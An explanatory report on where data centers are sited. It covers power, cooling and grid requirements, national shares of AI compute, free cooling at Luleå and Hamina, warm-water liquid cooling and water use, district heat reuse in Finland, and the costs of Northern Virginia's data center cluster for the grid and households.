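# Where data centers are built: cold climates, power lines and the case for spreading computing capacity across countries

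## What a data center needs and where the world's capacity sits

A data center is a building, or a campus of them, that houses servers, storage systems and the network equipment that connects them. Video streams, cloud files and chatbot replies all come from data centers. Most of the demand for AI capacity comes from a few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which the industry calls hyperscalers. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialist developers often buy the land, secure the power permits and install the electrical and cooling equipment. The hyperscalers then lease the space and bring their own machines.

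An AI data center has the same parts in different proportions. Its core is thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which divide one calculation among themselves and exchange partial results over very fast internal links. These chips use so much power in so little space that moving air can barely remove the heat, so newer halls run a liquid past them instead (liquid cooling). The largest sites have also grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports on its page *AI data centers* that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

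Operators describe the size of a data center in units of electric power. The IT load is the power that the servers, storage and network equipment themselves draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment come on top. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, expresses that overhead as a ratio:

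PUE = total power drawn by the facility ÷ IT load

A site with an IT load of 100 MW draws 150 MW at a PUE of 1.5 and 110 MW at a PUE of 1.1. Over a year of continuous running, the 40 MW difference comes to about 350 gigawatt-hours. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Because PUE measures only overhead, a hall full of obsolete servers can have an excellent PUE while doing little computing for its electricity.

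### What a site must supply

*Which country in Europe has the most data centres*, by Yanatma, lists four conditions that the World Bank says decide where investors put cloud infrastructure: reliable and affordable energy, resilient broadband, favorable geography with access to land, and a stable political and business environment. For AI, it helps to treat cooling separately from geography, which makes five conditions: power, cooling, network links, land and legal permission.

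Power is usually the hardest requirement to meet. The servers run day and night, and a large site needs more electricity than most points on a grid can spare. The transmission grid, the high-voltage lines that carry bulk electricity over long distances, must have free capacity at the site, and often the grid operator has to build a substation or a new line first. Until then the project waits in a connection queue, the list of projects waiting for the operator to approve and build their link. *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of what drives returns on data centers, concluded that getting a site running quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax incentives. Some developers avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power.

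Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. A chiller, or refrigeration machine, uses electricity to cool water or air below the outdoor temperature. In a cold climate, outdoor air or natural water can provide much of the cooling without a chiller (free cooling). Many older facilities evaporate water in cooling towers and never recover it. Newer systems pump the same liquid around a closed loop, much like a car radiator, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, which summarizes a 2026 survey by the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body. The IDCA therefore thinks much of the public worry about water is misplaced. But a site with a closed loop still consumes water if the loop releases its heat through an evaporative cooling tower.

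A data center needs fiber-optic network links, preferably by several routes. These links largely explain where older data centers were built. Europe's established markets are Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and Yanatma attributes their lead to good connections, large internet exchange points (where networks hand traffic to one another) and business from finance and technology firms.

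The size of a site matters more than its price, because a bigger site spreads the fixed costs of the plot, the grid connection and the cooling plant over more capacity. Legal permission covers building and environmental permits, the right to connect to the grid, and rules on which data may leave the country. Governments can use it to attract projects, as Malaysia does with an office that speeds up permits, or to stop them. The IDCA found that once data centers use about 5% of a country's electricity, public opposition rises and governments tend to turn from incentives to regulation. Ireland, at 8.2%, and Singapore, at 19.5%, are well past that point. The 5% figure is only a rough marker, because it comes from a correlation between countries and a national average can hide local crowding.

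### Training can sit far away; some inference cannot

Training builds a model from data in one very large job that can run for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of inference rises with the number of users in each country, while training takes a massive, concentrated block of compute whose cost doesn't depend on how many users a country has. Because no user is waiting for a reply from a training run, a developer can put it wherever power is available.

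Distance can be a problem for inference because it adds latency, the delay between a request and its response. Light covers about 200 kilometers of glass fiber in a millisecond, so every 100 kilometers between user and server adds at least one millisecond to the round trip. Between Frankfurt and Virginia that comes to about 65 milliseconds. Users won't notice this delay in a chatbot that needs several seconds to write its answer, or in a software agent that works on a program for an hour, but it can be too long for live speech or software that steers a machine. Much of inference, though not all, could therefore also run far from its users.

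Although anyone can rent compute remotely, the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives three reasons for governments to care where the machines are: latency, the local jobs and investment that a data center may bring, and jurisdiction, since a state can enforce its rules on machines within its borders. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) warns policymakers who think mainly about data and software that compute is not interchangeable between places, because power, cooling, latency and reliability limit where it can go.

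### Who has how much

Nobody keeps an official register of the world's data centers, so every national share is an estimate that depends on what the estimator counted. Epoch AI publishes two of the five measures below. One adds up the performance of the GPU clusters its researchers could identify. The other, which *Geopolitics of AI* introduced in October 2026, tracks chips through customs records.

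| What the figure counts | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facilities, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 2,269 (EU) | Yanatma |
| Electricity used by all data centers, 2024 | 183 TWh (44%) | 102 TWh (25%) | 68 TWh (16%) | Aykut and colleagues |
| Power capacity of all data centers, 2026 | 29.2 GW (43%) | 8.5 GW (13%) | Germany 5.5 GW (8%), UK 2 GW (3%) | Computer Weekly |
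| Performance of known AI clusters, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) | Epoch AI; Abecassis and colleagues |
| Performance of AI chips acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | no figure | Epoch AI |

The number of facilities is the least useful of these measures. It puts Germany and the United Kingdom ahead of China because a small server hall counts the same as a gigawatt campus.

The electricity figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and cover all data center uses, including email and video as well as AI. The United States, China and Europe together used about 85% of the world total of 416 terawatt-hours (TWh). The agency projects that the world total will reach 946 TWh in 2030, with 426 in the United States, 277 in China and 113 in Europe. Under that projection, the combined American and Chinese share would rise from 69% to 74%, and Europe's would shrink to 12%.

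The IDCA's survey put the world's data center power capacity at 67.7 GW, with 69% of it in the United States, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its figure for China, 8.5 GW or 13% of the total, does not fit the IEA's estimate that Chinese data centers used 102 TWh in 2024. Even at full load all year, that capacity would use only about 74 TWh. The IDCA probably missed some of China's data centers or counted only the IT load, so the 13% is better treated as a minimum.

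AI still accounts for the smaller part of data center capacity. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 GW, about a seventh of the IDCA's total, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. (An H100 equivalent is a chip's performance measured against Nvidia's H100 processor.) A country's share of all data centers therefore mostly reflects what companies built there for other purposes, and the American lead in AI compute is much larger than its lead in data centers overall.

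The US share of AI computing is less certain than the often-repeated 75% suggests. That figure describes GPU clusters as of May 2025, and the EU's 5% comes from the same data. The source, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance but describes the split between countries as broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only systems that could be verified. Abecassis and colleagues counted about 1.4 million H100 equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined in October 2025, while Epoch AI's worldwide figure three months later was over 15 million. By that rough comparison, the cluster data missed about nine tenths of the chips.

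The customs method avoids this problem because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging and leave a trade record when they leave the island. It puts China's share of compute at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker, partly because of American export controls. The American share of newly acquired compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, above the average since 2022, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the analysis. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

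Any count based on customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 10% estimate of China's share left out all of those chips, the real share would be nearer 15%, still about a fifth of the American share.

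All of these shares also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the doubling time of new AI computing capacity at nine months, and at that rate about half of all the AI compute ever sold is less than nine months old. Europe's place could change for the same reason. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the continent's AI data centers will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026, most of it in the Nordic countries, and almost 21 GW by 2031, with France in the lead. It assumes that companies and governments will mostly build what they have announced.

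*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) counts the countries where the public can rent AI compute. It covers the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) of nine large providers with about 70% of the world market, and records which regions offered AI chips. Its latest figure, quoted by Deloitte, is 34 countries, 24 of them with chips suited to training. Press accounts of the same census give slightly lower totals, 32 in TechRepublic's *Global Divide* and 33 in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In the 33-country version, 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips. Brazil was the only country in South America with them, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

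The method records whether a location has chips, but not how many. The EU, with 27 such regions, therefore appears nearly level with the United States, with 26, although American clusters had about fifteen times the EU's computing performance in 2025. The method also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and small local providers, so a country missing from the list may still have some AI compute. A country on the list may have no control over the machines, since most of the providers are American or Chinese.

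A handful of countries hold most of the world's data centers, and one of them holds about three quarters of the compute that matters most for advanced AI. Why is capacity so concentrated, when a training run could in principle happen anywhere with enough power and a fiber line? And should it be, when other countries increasingly depend on machines they do not host?

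## Luleå and Hamina: what a cold climate saves

Cold weather is the most obvious reason to build a data center far from its users, because the operator can cool it with cold outside air or water and leave the chillers off or never buy any. Two large sites on the Baltic coast, in Luleå, Sweden, and Hamina, Finland, rely on this method, called free cooling.

Facebook, now Meta, opened its first data center outside the United States on June 12, 2013, in Luleå, a town in northern Sweden about 100 kilometers south of the Arctic Circle. The average temperature there is around 2 °C. According to The Next Web's *Facebook opens its first data center outside the US* (2013), the temperature had not stayed above 30 °C for more than 24 hours since 1961. The building has no refrigeration machines, as the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Facebook profiles cooled down through polar wind* describes.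 Rooftop fans draw in outdoor air, filters clean it, and humidifiers add moisture, because very dry air lets static electricity build up around the electronics. The halls stay at 20 to 22 °C, and some of the servers' heat warms the staff offices.

When the Luleå data center opened, Facebook reported an average PUE of 1.07 in early tests, according to Converge Digest's *Facebook’s Arctic Circle Data Center Boasts 1.07 PUE* (2013). Early tests don't cover a full year of operation, but the figure is plausible for a building with no chillers. Facebook may not have needed an Arctic site to reach it, since its earlier data centers in Prineville, Oregon, and Forest City, North Carolina, also cool entirely with outdoor air, according to *Facebook Travels Abroad* by DPR Construction, one of the firms that built Luleå. When Facebook confirmed the site in 2011, its director of site operations, Tom Furlong,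 cited the climate along with clean power, land and skilled workers.

Google cools its data center in Hamina, on the southeastern coast of Finland, with seawater instead of outside air. Google bought a disused paper mill there in March 2009 and finished the first phase of converting it in September 2011, with an initial investment of €200 million, according to Google's *Hamina, Finland*. The mill came with tunnels through the granite, a pipe two meters wide and a pumping station, which now bring in cold water from the Gulf of Finland. Silicon UK's *Green Google’s Sea Change In Data Centre Design* describes how Google filters the seawater four times and uses heat exchangers to limit corrosion from the salt. Hamina's PUE is 1.10. In September 2026, Google announced another €13 billion of investment in Finland over two years.

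### How heat leaves a server

Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler, so a cooling system is a chain of steps from the chip to the outdoors. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, follows the heat through a conventional data center:

1. Air or liquid flows past the hot chips, picks up their heat and leaves the rack warm.
2. In a heat exchanger, the warm air or liquid passes its heat to a separate loop of chilled water and returns to the rack cool.
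3. The chilled water, now warmer, flows to the chiller, which cools it again and moves the heat into a third loop.
4. The third loop carries the heat to a cooling tower on the roof or beside the building. Fans pull outdoor air through falling water, part of the water evaporates, and the heat leaves with the damp air.

The chiller uses much more electricity than the pumps and fans in the rest of the chain. It works like a kitchen refrigerator. A refrigerant evaporates at low pressure and absorbs heat from the chilled water. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the third loop, and the vapor condenses and releases its heat into that loop. The compressor uses a lot of electricity to move heat from the cool water to the warmer outdoors.

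When the outdoor air is a few degrees cooler than the water the racks need, heat flows outward on its own and the operator can switch off the compressor. The gap is needed because heat exchangers are never perfect. Masanet's rule of thumb for dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, is 5 °C, so cooling water to 45 °C requires outdoor air no warmer than 40 °C.

*Optimized data center site selection* (Turek and Radgen, 2021) models a small German data center whose coolant has to return at 20 °C. Below 10 °C outdoors, fans and pumps are enough. Between 10 and 16 °C, the system also sprays water over the cooler so that evaporation helps. Above 16 °C, the chiller has to run. In a town with an average temperature of 2 °C, such a system would rarely need its chiller. The Luleå site has even fewer cooling steps because it sends outdoor air straight through the servers, and the Hamina site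 uses seawater in place of both the chiller and the cooling tower.

### What the saving is worth

A data center with an IT load of 100 MW uses 20 MW less power at a PUE of 1.10 than at 1.30, which saves about 175 GWh over a year at full load. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth about $13 million a year, or 15% of the roughly $85 million the site would pay for electricity at the higher PUE. Each 0.01 reduction in PUE saves 1 MW, or roughly $660,000 a year.

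A low PUE also lets a site run more servers on a limited grid connection. A site with a 130 MW connection can run 100 MW of servers at a PUE of 1.30 and 118 MW at 1.10. For a developer who cannot get a bigger connection, the extra 18 MW of servers may be worth much more than the cheaper electricity.

How much of a gap like this comes from the climate? Google's own figures suggest a small part. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists the PUE of each large campus over the latest twelve months:

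| Google campus | PUE |
|---|---|
| Lancaster, Ohio | 1.04 |
| Fredericia, Denmark | 1.06 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia (two facilities) | 1.08 |
| All large Google data centers | 1.09 |
| Hamina, Finland | 1.10 |
| Singapore (two facilities) | 1.12 and 1.14 |
| Storey County, Nevada | 1.15 |

Hamina's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is slightly worse than Google's average and worse than that of Northern Virginia, which has hot summers. Even in tropical Singapore, PUE is only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than in Hamina. On a 100 MW site, a difference of 0.04 costs about $2.6 million a year. Google quotes an industry average of 1.56, so a company's engineering seems to matter far more than a site's latitude.

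The comparison is somewhat biased against cold sites, however. The Hamina data center opened in 2011 in a converted mill, and its age may hide part of the benefit of its location. PUE also leaves out water use, so the table doesn't show how much water a campus in a warm place may evaporate to get a low PUE.

Turek and Radgen avoided the first problem by holding the equipment constant. They placed the same model data center on every square kilometer of Baden-Württemberg, a state in southwestern Germany with both mountains and warm valleys, and calculated a year of cooling from hourly temperatures. Moving to the best spot within 100 kilometers saved 37% of the cooling plant's electricity on average. Because the cooling plant was already efficient, the median saving was only 175 MWh a year for a data center with an average IT load of 0.78 MW, or about 2.6% of what the servers used. At 7.5 cents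 per kilowatt-hour, the same percentage saving at a 100 MW site would be worth about $1.7 million a year.

The $13 million in the example is what a good cooling system saves compared with a mediocre one. A cold climate makes a good system easier to build, but operators in mild places can often build one too. The Carnegie Endowment's study also found that developers gain more from getting a site running quickly than from cheap energy.

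### Warm water and 57 cities

Liquid cooling further weakens the case for cold places. Air carries heat poorly, so an air-cooled hall has to keep its air fairly cool. Liquid absorbs much more heat and flows through metal plates fixed directly to the chips, so it can cool them even when it arrives warm. Wade Vinson of Nvidia explained in 2024 that the company's chips run at 85 to 90 °C, so water at 45 °C is cool enough for them. The warmer the water can be, the more places can use outdoor air to cool it.

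In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (November 2026), Zhang, Masanet and Wang modeled a liquid-cooled rack using weather data for a typical year in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. They varied the temperature of the water entering the rack from 20 to 50 °C and compared two cooling systems. An evaporative system sprays water over coils and can cool them below the temperature of the surrounding air, while a dry system only blows air over them and can't. For each combination, the researchers counted the hours in which the chillers could stay off. They treated a climate zone as suitable for free cooling if the chillers could stay off for at least 99.5% of the year, or all but about 44 hours.

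Evaporative cooling was enough in every climate zone once the water entering the racks was at 33 °C, while dry cooling needed water at 49 °C. These thresholds use the average of each zone's cities, but they also held for 56 of the 57 cities individually. The exception was Abu Dhabi, which needed water one degree warmer for both methods. With water at 45 °C, dry cooling alone was enough on 77.2% of the world's land area, and at 40 °C on 71.0%.

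The 45 °C figure matters because Nvidia's Rubin systems, its 2026 generation, accept that temperature. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a trade show audience that "no water chillers are necessary" at 45 °C and estimated a saving of about 6% of the world's data center power. Shares in chiller makers fell, some by as much as 10%, according to the Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026), whose full title adds that data centers do need them. In 2024 Vinson had gone further than Huang and promised "a dry cooler everywhere in the world". The model doesn't support that promise, because nearly a quarter of the land area falls short at 45 °C and including the hottest zones takes 49 °C. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* is more careful, promising that dry coolers will do the job "for much of the year".

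Operators also run their equipment cooler than the hardware requires. Chien, who directs a research center on efficient computing, told Fortune (2026) that the industry standard is 30 °C, which requires much more air conditioning. In Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*, Alex Cordovil of the research firm Dell'Oro Group explained that operators prefer to run their GPUs a little cooler so that the chips can keep a higher clock speed. He expects them to keep chillers as insurance against a data center going down in a heat wave. The 57-city study doesn't remove this worry, because weather data for a typical year leave out the extreme days by design, and the 44 hours that the threshold allows for are likely to be the hottest of the year. An operator in a warm place must either buy chillers for those hours or accept that some servers will have to slow down,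 a choice that operators in Luleå rarely face.

The result is also limited in scope, because the study covers liquid-cooled racks and AI chips account for only about a seventh of the world's data center capacity. A hall of ordinary air-cooled servers still gains as much from a cold climate as it did in 2013.

In the newest AI halls, though, climate now changes PUE only slightly. Across all the climates and water temperatures that Zhang and colleagues modeled, PUE ranged from 1.07 to 1.18 with evaporative cooling and from 1.07 to 1.19 with dry cooling. These values assume very efficient electrical equipment, and an actual building would have a somewhat higher PUE. On a 100 MW site, the gap between the lowest and highest PUE with dry cooling is about 12 MW, or $8 million a year, and an operator in a hot place can avoid most of that by running the cooling water warmer.

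### Cooler chips and the limits of PUE

Warmer cooling water increases the power servers use, and PUE doesn't capture this increase. Hotter chips leak more current, so they draw more power for the same work. Zhang and colleagues fitted a line to measurements that other researchers had published in 2025, from a GPU server running a training job with coolant at 24, 39 and 47 °C. On that line, server power rises by about 0.28% per degree, or about 7% from 20 to 45 °C.

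The extra power goes into the servers, so it counts as IT load and increases the denominator of PUE. The ratio can therefore improve while the electricity bill grows. The table shows this for two imaginary sites whose servers would draw 100 MW with water at 20 °C. The hot site's PUE values are the rounded ends of the study's range for dry cooling. The cold site's 1.08 is an assumption, chosen because a cold place needs hardly any chilling even to supply cool water.

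| | Cold site, 20 °C water | Cold site, 45 °C water | Hot site, 20 °C water | Hot site, 45 °C water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 100 MW | 107 MW | 100 MW | 107 MW |
| PUE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| Total power | 108 MW | 114.5 MW | 119 MW | 114.5 MW |

At the hot site, warm water saves 4.5 MW because the chillers it replaces used more power than the warmer chips now waste. At the cold site, the same change lowers the PUE but increases power use by 6.5 MW. In most places, the best temperature for total energy use is somewhere in between and depends on the climate. For evaporative systems, Zhang and colleagues put it at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco.

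Cold places therefore have an advantage that PUE comparisons don't show. They can supply cool water all year without chillers, so their chips run cool and waste less electricity. In the example, the cold site at its better setting uses 6.5 MW less than the hot site at 45 °C, which saves about $4 million a year. The hot site could narrow the gap by choosing an intermediate temperature. If Cordovil is right about clock speeds, cooler chips may also do more computing, which could be worth more than the electricity saved.

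But the 7% comes from measurements of one server, and later hardware may behave differently. Better cold plates could keep the chips cool even with warm water, and the researchers write that it is unclear whether Rubin's power draw stays constant at 45 °C. If it does, most of this advantage disappears.

### Cooling without water

Evaporative cooling works almost anywhere, but it uses up water. The usual measure is water usage effectiveness, the liters of water a site consumes for each kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses. Zhang and colleagues calculated a range of 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour for evaporative systems, with the highest values in hot, dry regions and the lowest in cool ones. For 100 MW of IT load at full power, that is between 330 million and 2.3 billion liters a year. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed about 1.3 billion liters in 2021, 29% of the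 city's total.

Dry cooling uses no water for heat rejection, and in a cold climate it works without warm coolant or a chiller. Operators elsewhere have to evaporate water, run chillers more often, or let the chips run hotter, which increases the power lost to leakage current. Evaporation consumes the most water in dry regions, where water is often scarce.

The choice between dry and evaporative cooling is less harsh than it used to be. In about three quarters of the combinations that Zhang and colleagues examined, dry cooling had a slightly lower PUE because it has no spray pumps to run. This assumes that the pumps run whenever the evaporative system is on and the weather is above freezing, which is common but wasteful. Operators can also spray only when it's warm. Under the study's standard assumption of spraying at nearly all temperatures above freezing, median water use was 1.21 liters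 per kilowatt-hour. It fell to 0.37 with spraying only above 20 °C outdoors, and to 0.03 with spraying only above 30 °C. A town in northern Sweden would rarely reach either temperature.

Nvidia's chief sustainability officer, Josh Parker, told Axios in June 2026 that the water challenge for data centers was "largely solved" (*Nvidia says AI's water challenge is largely solved*, 2026). That is close to true of the water used for cooling at a new site that runs its coolant at 45 °C in a suitable climate. It isn't true of the many existing sites with cooling towers, or of new ones whose operators stay at 30 °C and choose evaporation. Chien expects liquid cooling to greatly reduce the need for water, but he considers zero water use unrealistic and notes that the systems are expensive. Masanet adds that even a closed loop needs water for its first filling. Neither Parker's claim nor the 57-city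 study covers the water that power plants consume to generate the electricity, which can be considerable.

Outside estimates of data center water use are also unreliable. Masanet reviewed 31 studies and showed, in an American example, that differences in method alone could change the result about 24-fold. Many operators don't publish figures for individual sites, so a town estimating how much water a planned data center will need should ask for the cooling design and the water temperature.

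The Hamina data center uses seawater for cooling, so it doesn't compete with the town for fresh water. Few other sites could copy this cheaply, because Google took over the tunnels and pumping station from the mill.

### Selling the heat

A cold climate also provides customers for a data center's waste heat. Many Nordic towns have district heating, a network of pipes that carries hot water from central plants to homes and offices. The water that leaves a data center is usually too cool for these networks, so a heat pump has to raise its temperature. A heat pump is the same kind of machine as a chiller, but the operator uses the heat it gives off. The heat pump has less work to do when the coolant leaves the servers warmer, so a site that sells its heat has a reason to run its chips warmer than it otherwise would in a cold place.

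A cold climate alone isn't enough for a data center to sell its waste heat. District Energy's *When data centers heat cities* (2026) attributes Finland's success to high demand for heat, largely decarbonized electricity and a dense network of pipes. Up to half of Finnish homes are connected to district heating, compared with about 5% in France. Even in a cold place, a data center without such a network has nobody to sell its heat to. When the Luleå data center opened, its servers heated only the company's own offices.

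The Hamina site now supplies heat to homes and businesses in the town. The local utility, Haminan Energia, expected this heat to cover 80% of the heating network's annual demand, according to Energi Media's *Hamina Finland Google data centre to supply 80 per cent*. The share is high because the town is small and the data center is large. Google gives the heat away, but it gains goodwill in a place where it wants to keep building.

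In Ivalo, a village in Finnish Lapland, the company E-Heat installed a 1.8 MW module on about 80 square meters beside the local heating company. BeBeez (2026) reported in January 2026 that the module was due to cover around half of the heating network's needs. It has supplied heat since March, and All Things Nordic's *Ivalo Data Centre Turns Computing Into District Heat in Finnish Sápmi* (2026) put its share in November at around one-fifth. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a share of peak demand can differ widely from a share of a year's heat. If they do, the network would need other heat sources to cover the difference.

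The largest test of reusing server heat is in Espoo, next to Helsinki. The energy company Fortum has spent about €225 million on heat pump plants beside two data center sites that Microsoft is building in Espoo and neighboring Kirkkonummi. Fortum (2026) expects the servers to supply about 40% of the 2 TWh of heat that 250,000 users need each year. That is 0.8 TWh a year, or about 91 MW on average. The plants started up in spring 2026, but for now they take heat from the outdoor air and electric boilers. Microsoft's waste heat will arrive in stages from 2027, as the company completes its buildings.

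This leaves the heating company dependent on decisions it doesn't make. In a November 2026 commentary, *Who Pays for the Nordic AI Boom?*, Teige warns that Nordic communities have invested in heating based on choices by American companies. If the servers run less than planned, the heating companies will need more heat from other sources. A data center operator can reduce the heat by delaying a building, moving work to another region or switching to more efficient chips.

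Espoo's residents are unlikely to go cold as a result. The plants have 40 heat pumps that draw on outdoor air, electric boilers with a capacity of 200 MW and a tank that stores 800 MWh of heat. The risk is mainly financial, because Fortum would have to buy more electricity to replace the missing heat, probably most in cold weather, when heat pumps that use outdoor air are less efficient. A small network would find that cost harder to absorb. Any town can protect itself by keeping enough other heating capacity and settling in the contract who pays for using it.

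## Northern Virginia: why data centers cluster and what the cluster costs

Northern Virginia, next to Washington, D.C., is the largest data center market in the world, despite having hot, humid summers and no cold seawater for cooling. According to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's research staff, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the region held 13% of the world's reported operating capacity and 25% of the capacity in the Americas. That was more than twice as much capacity as Beijing, the next largest market. Data centers across the state drew about 5,050 MW, roughly as much as 2 million Virginia households. About half of the industry is in Loudoun County, where the area north of Dulles airport is known as Data Center Alley. George Mason University (2026) still ranks these figures among the most reliable available, but advises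 readers to treat the fast-growing ones as a snapshot.

### How the cluster formed

In the mid-20th century, data processing companies settled in Northern Virginia to be near the federal agencies that hired them. In the 1990s an internet exchange point opened there, and telecommunications and early internet companies followed. They built a dense fiber network, and the region also had cheap, reliable electricity and open land.

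In 2010 Virginia exempted data centers from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators. About 90% of the industry uses the exemption, which saved it $928 million in fiscal year 2023. Companies told JLARC that the exemption is a major factor when they choose a site. But it applies across the state, while 80% of Virginia's data centers are in three localities (Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax). So it may explain why companies choose Virginia over another state, but not why they choose Loudoun over the rest of Virginia.

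The better explanation is that each new data center makes the next one cheaper. Suppose a fiber route into a county costs $20 million. A single data center would pay all of it, while ten sharing the route would pay $2 million each. Companies in a cluster can also link their machines directly with short cables, so a newcomer can connect to all its neighbors at once. Among *n* companies there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so 10 companies have 45 and 20 companies have 190.

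Builders and suppliers also cluster. Construction crews in Northern Virginia can finish one data center and start another nearby, and makers of electrical and cooling equipment have opened or expanded plants in the state. One electrical workers' union told JLARC that its apprenticeship classes had grown from 300 to 500 people in a few years.

The design of cloud services gives providers an even stronger reason to build sites close together. To avoid losing a customer's bank transfer if one building burns down, a cloud provider writes each change to machines in at least two buildings and confirms it only when both copies are safe. Engineers call this synchronous replication. Each change has to wait for a round trip between the buildings, so a program that makes 200 changes one after another would spend at least 0.2 seconds waiting if the second copy were 100 kilometers away, and at least 13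 seconds if it were in Frankfurt. Amazon therefore divides each cloud region into several "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power supplies, and keeps them within about 100 kilometers of each other. Once a provider has one zone in Loudoun, its other zones have to be nearby, and customers who need fast access to their data have a reason to be nearby too.

Little of this matters for AI training, and JLARC expects that rural parts of Virginia could compete for that work if they prepare suitable land with access to power.

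Clustering also has drawbacks, some of which fall on others. A developer choosing a site in Loudoun weighs its own savings on fiber and labor against its own wait for electricity, but has no reason to count the longer wait it causes for the next applicant or the rise in other people's electricity bills. A cluster can therefore keep growing well past the point where another data center does more good than harm.

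### The wait for electricity

New data centers in Northern Virginia now wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A company can build a large data center in one to two years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. A developer who applied today could finish the building by 2028 but have no power for it until the early 2030s.

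Generating electricity on site doesn't always shorten the wait. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports waiting lists of four to seven years for new gas turbines and backlogs of several years for transformers and other grid equipment.

Virginia's electricity demand was flat from 2006 to 2020, so its utilities had little recent experience building quickly. JLARC's forecasters expected demand to double within ten years if nothing held it back. Even meeting half of that growth with gas, and ignoring the state's clean energy law, would take about one large 1,500 MW plant every two years for 15 years. JLARC found that utilities appeared able to make new customers wait when transmission capacity was short, but that the law was less clear when generating capacity was short. It recommended a law that would let utilities delay new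 customers in both cases, but not refuse them.

### Who pays for the grid

A utility usually pays for a new power line up front and recovers the money through all customers' electricity rates over 20 to 40 years. Substations are the main exception, because a large data center usually has one to itself or shares it with a few others. Dominion Energy, the main utility in the region, requires data centers to make minimum payments that cover the whole cost of their substations. Electric cooperatives charge data centers for their substations during construction.

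The utility divides the cost of power plants and high-voltage lines among groups of customers according to how much they use. Consultants hired by JLARC checked this division and found that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them. JLARC nevertheless expects data centers to raise households' bills.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a grid costs $1,000 a year and serves 100 units of demand, so each unit costs $10. A data center adds 50 units, and the new plants and lines it needs cost $800 a year. The grid now costs $1,800 for 150 units, or $12 each. The data center pays the same rate as everyone else, $600 in total, but the existing customers together pay $200 more than before. In the past, new factories didn't have this effect, because they arrived slowly and the grid had spare capacity.

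JLARC estimated how much this would add to the monthly bill of a typical Dominion household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2023 such a household paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission. The increases are in 2024 dollars:

| Data center growth | Clean energy law | Increase by 2030 | Increase by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecast demand | Met | $23 | $37 |
| All forecast demand | Ignored | $22 | $33 |
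| Half of forecast demand | Met | $7 | $14 |
| Half of forecast demand | Ignored | $6 | $14 |

Newkirk and colleagues quote only the $37, as others often do. That figure assumes that Virginia meets all of the forecast demand, which JLARC considers very difficult, so it is better read as the top of the range. Even a $14 increase would add 16% to the $90. The estimates also exclude local distribution and some transmission projects, so a household's total bill could rise by more.

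Households can also overpay because Dominion resets each group's share of generation costs only every two years. If data center growth lowers households' true share from 55% to 52% between resets, they keep paying the old share, which is $30 million too much on $1 billion of costs. They can also underpay when forecasts are too high. If the expected data centers never arrive, or several close, the remaining customers may have to pay for lines and power plants that nobody needs.

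JLARC suggested putting data centers in a separate customer group so that the utility could assign them more of the new costs. Virginia's regulator, the State Corporation Commission, approved such a group for Dominion's largest customers in November 2025. Starting in 2027, customers in the group will owe minimum payments even if they use less power than they reserved.

### The regional price of scarcity

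Virginia can't settle the matter alone, because its grid is part of a larger market. PJM, which coordinates the grid in Virginia and several other eastern and midwestern states, holds regular auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for these promises and pass the cost on to customers. If demand from Virginia's data centers contributes to a shortage, the price rises across the region, which can increase bills in New Jersey or Ohio.

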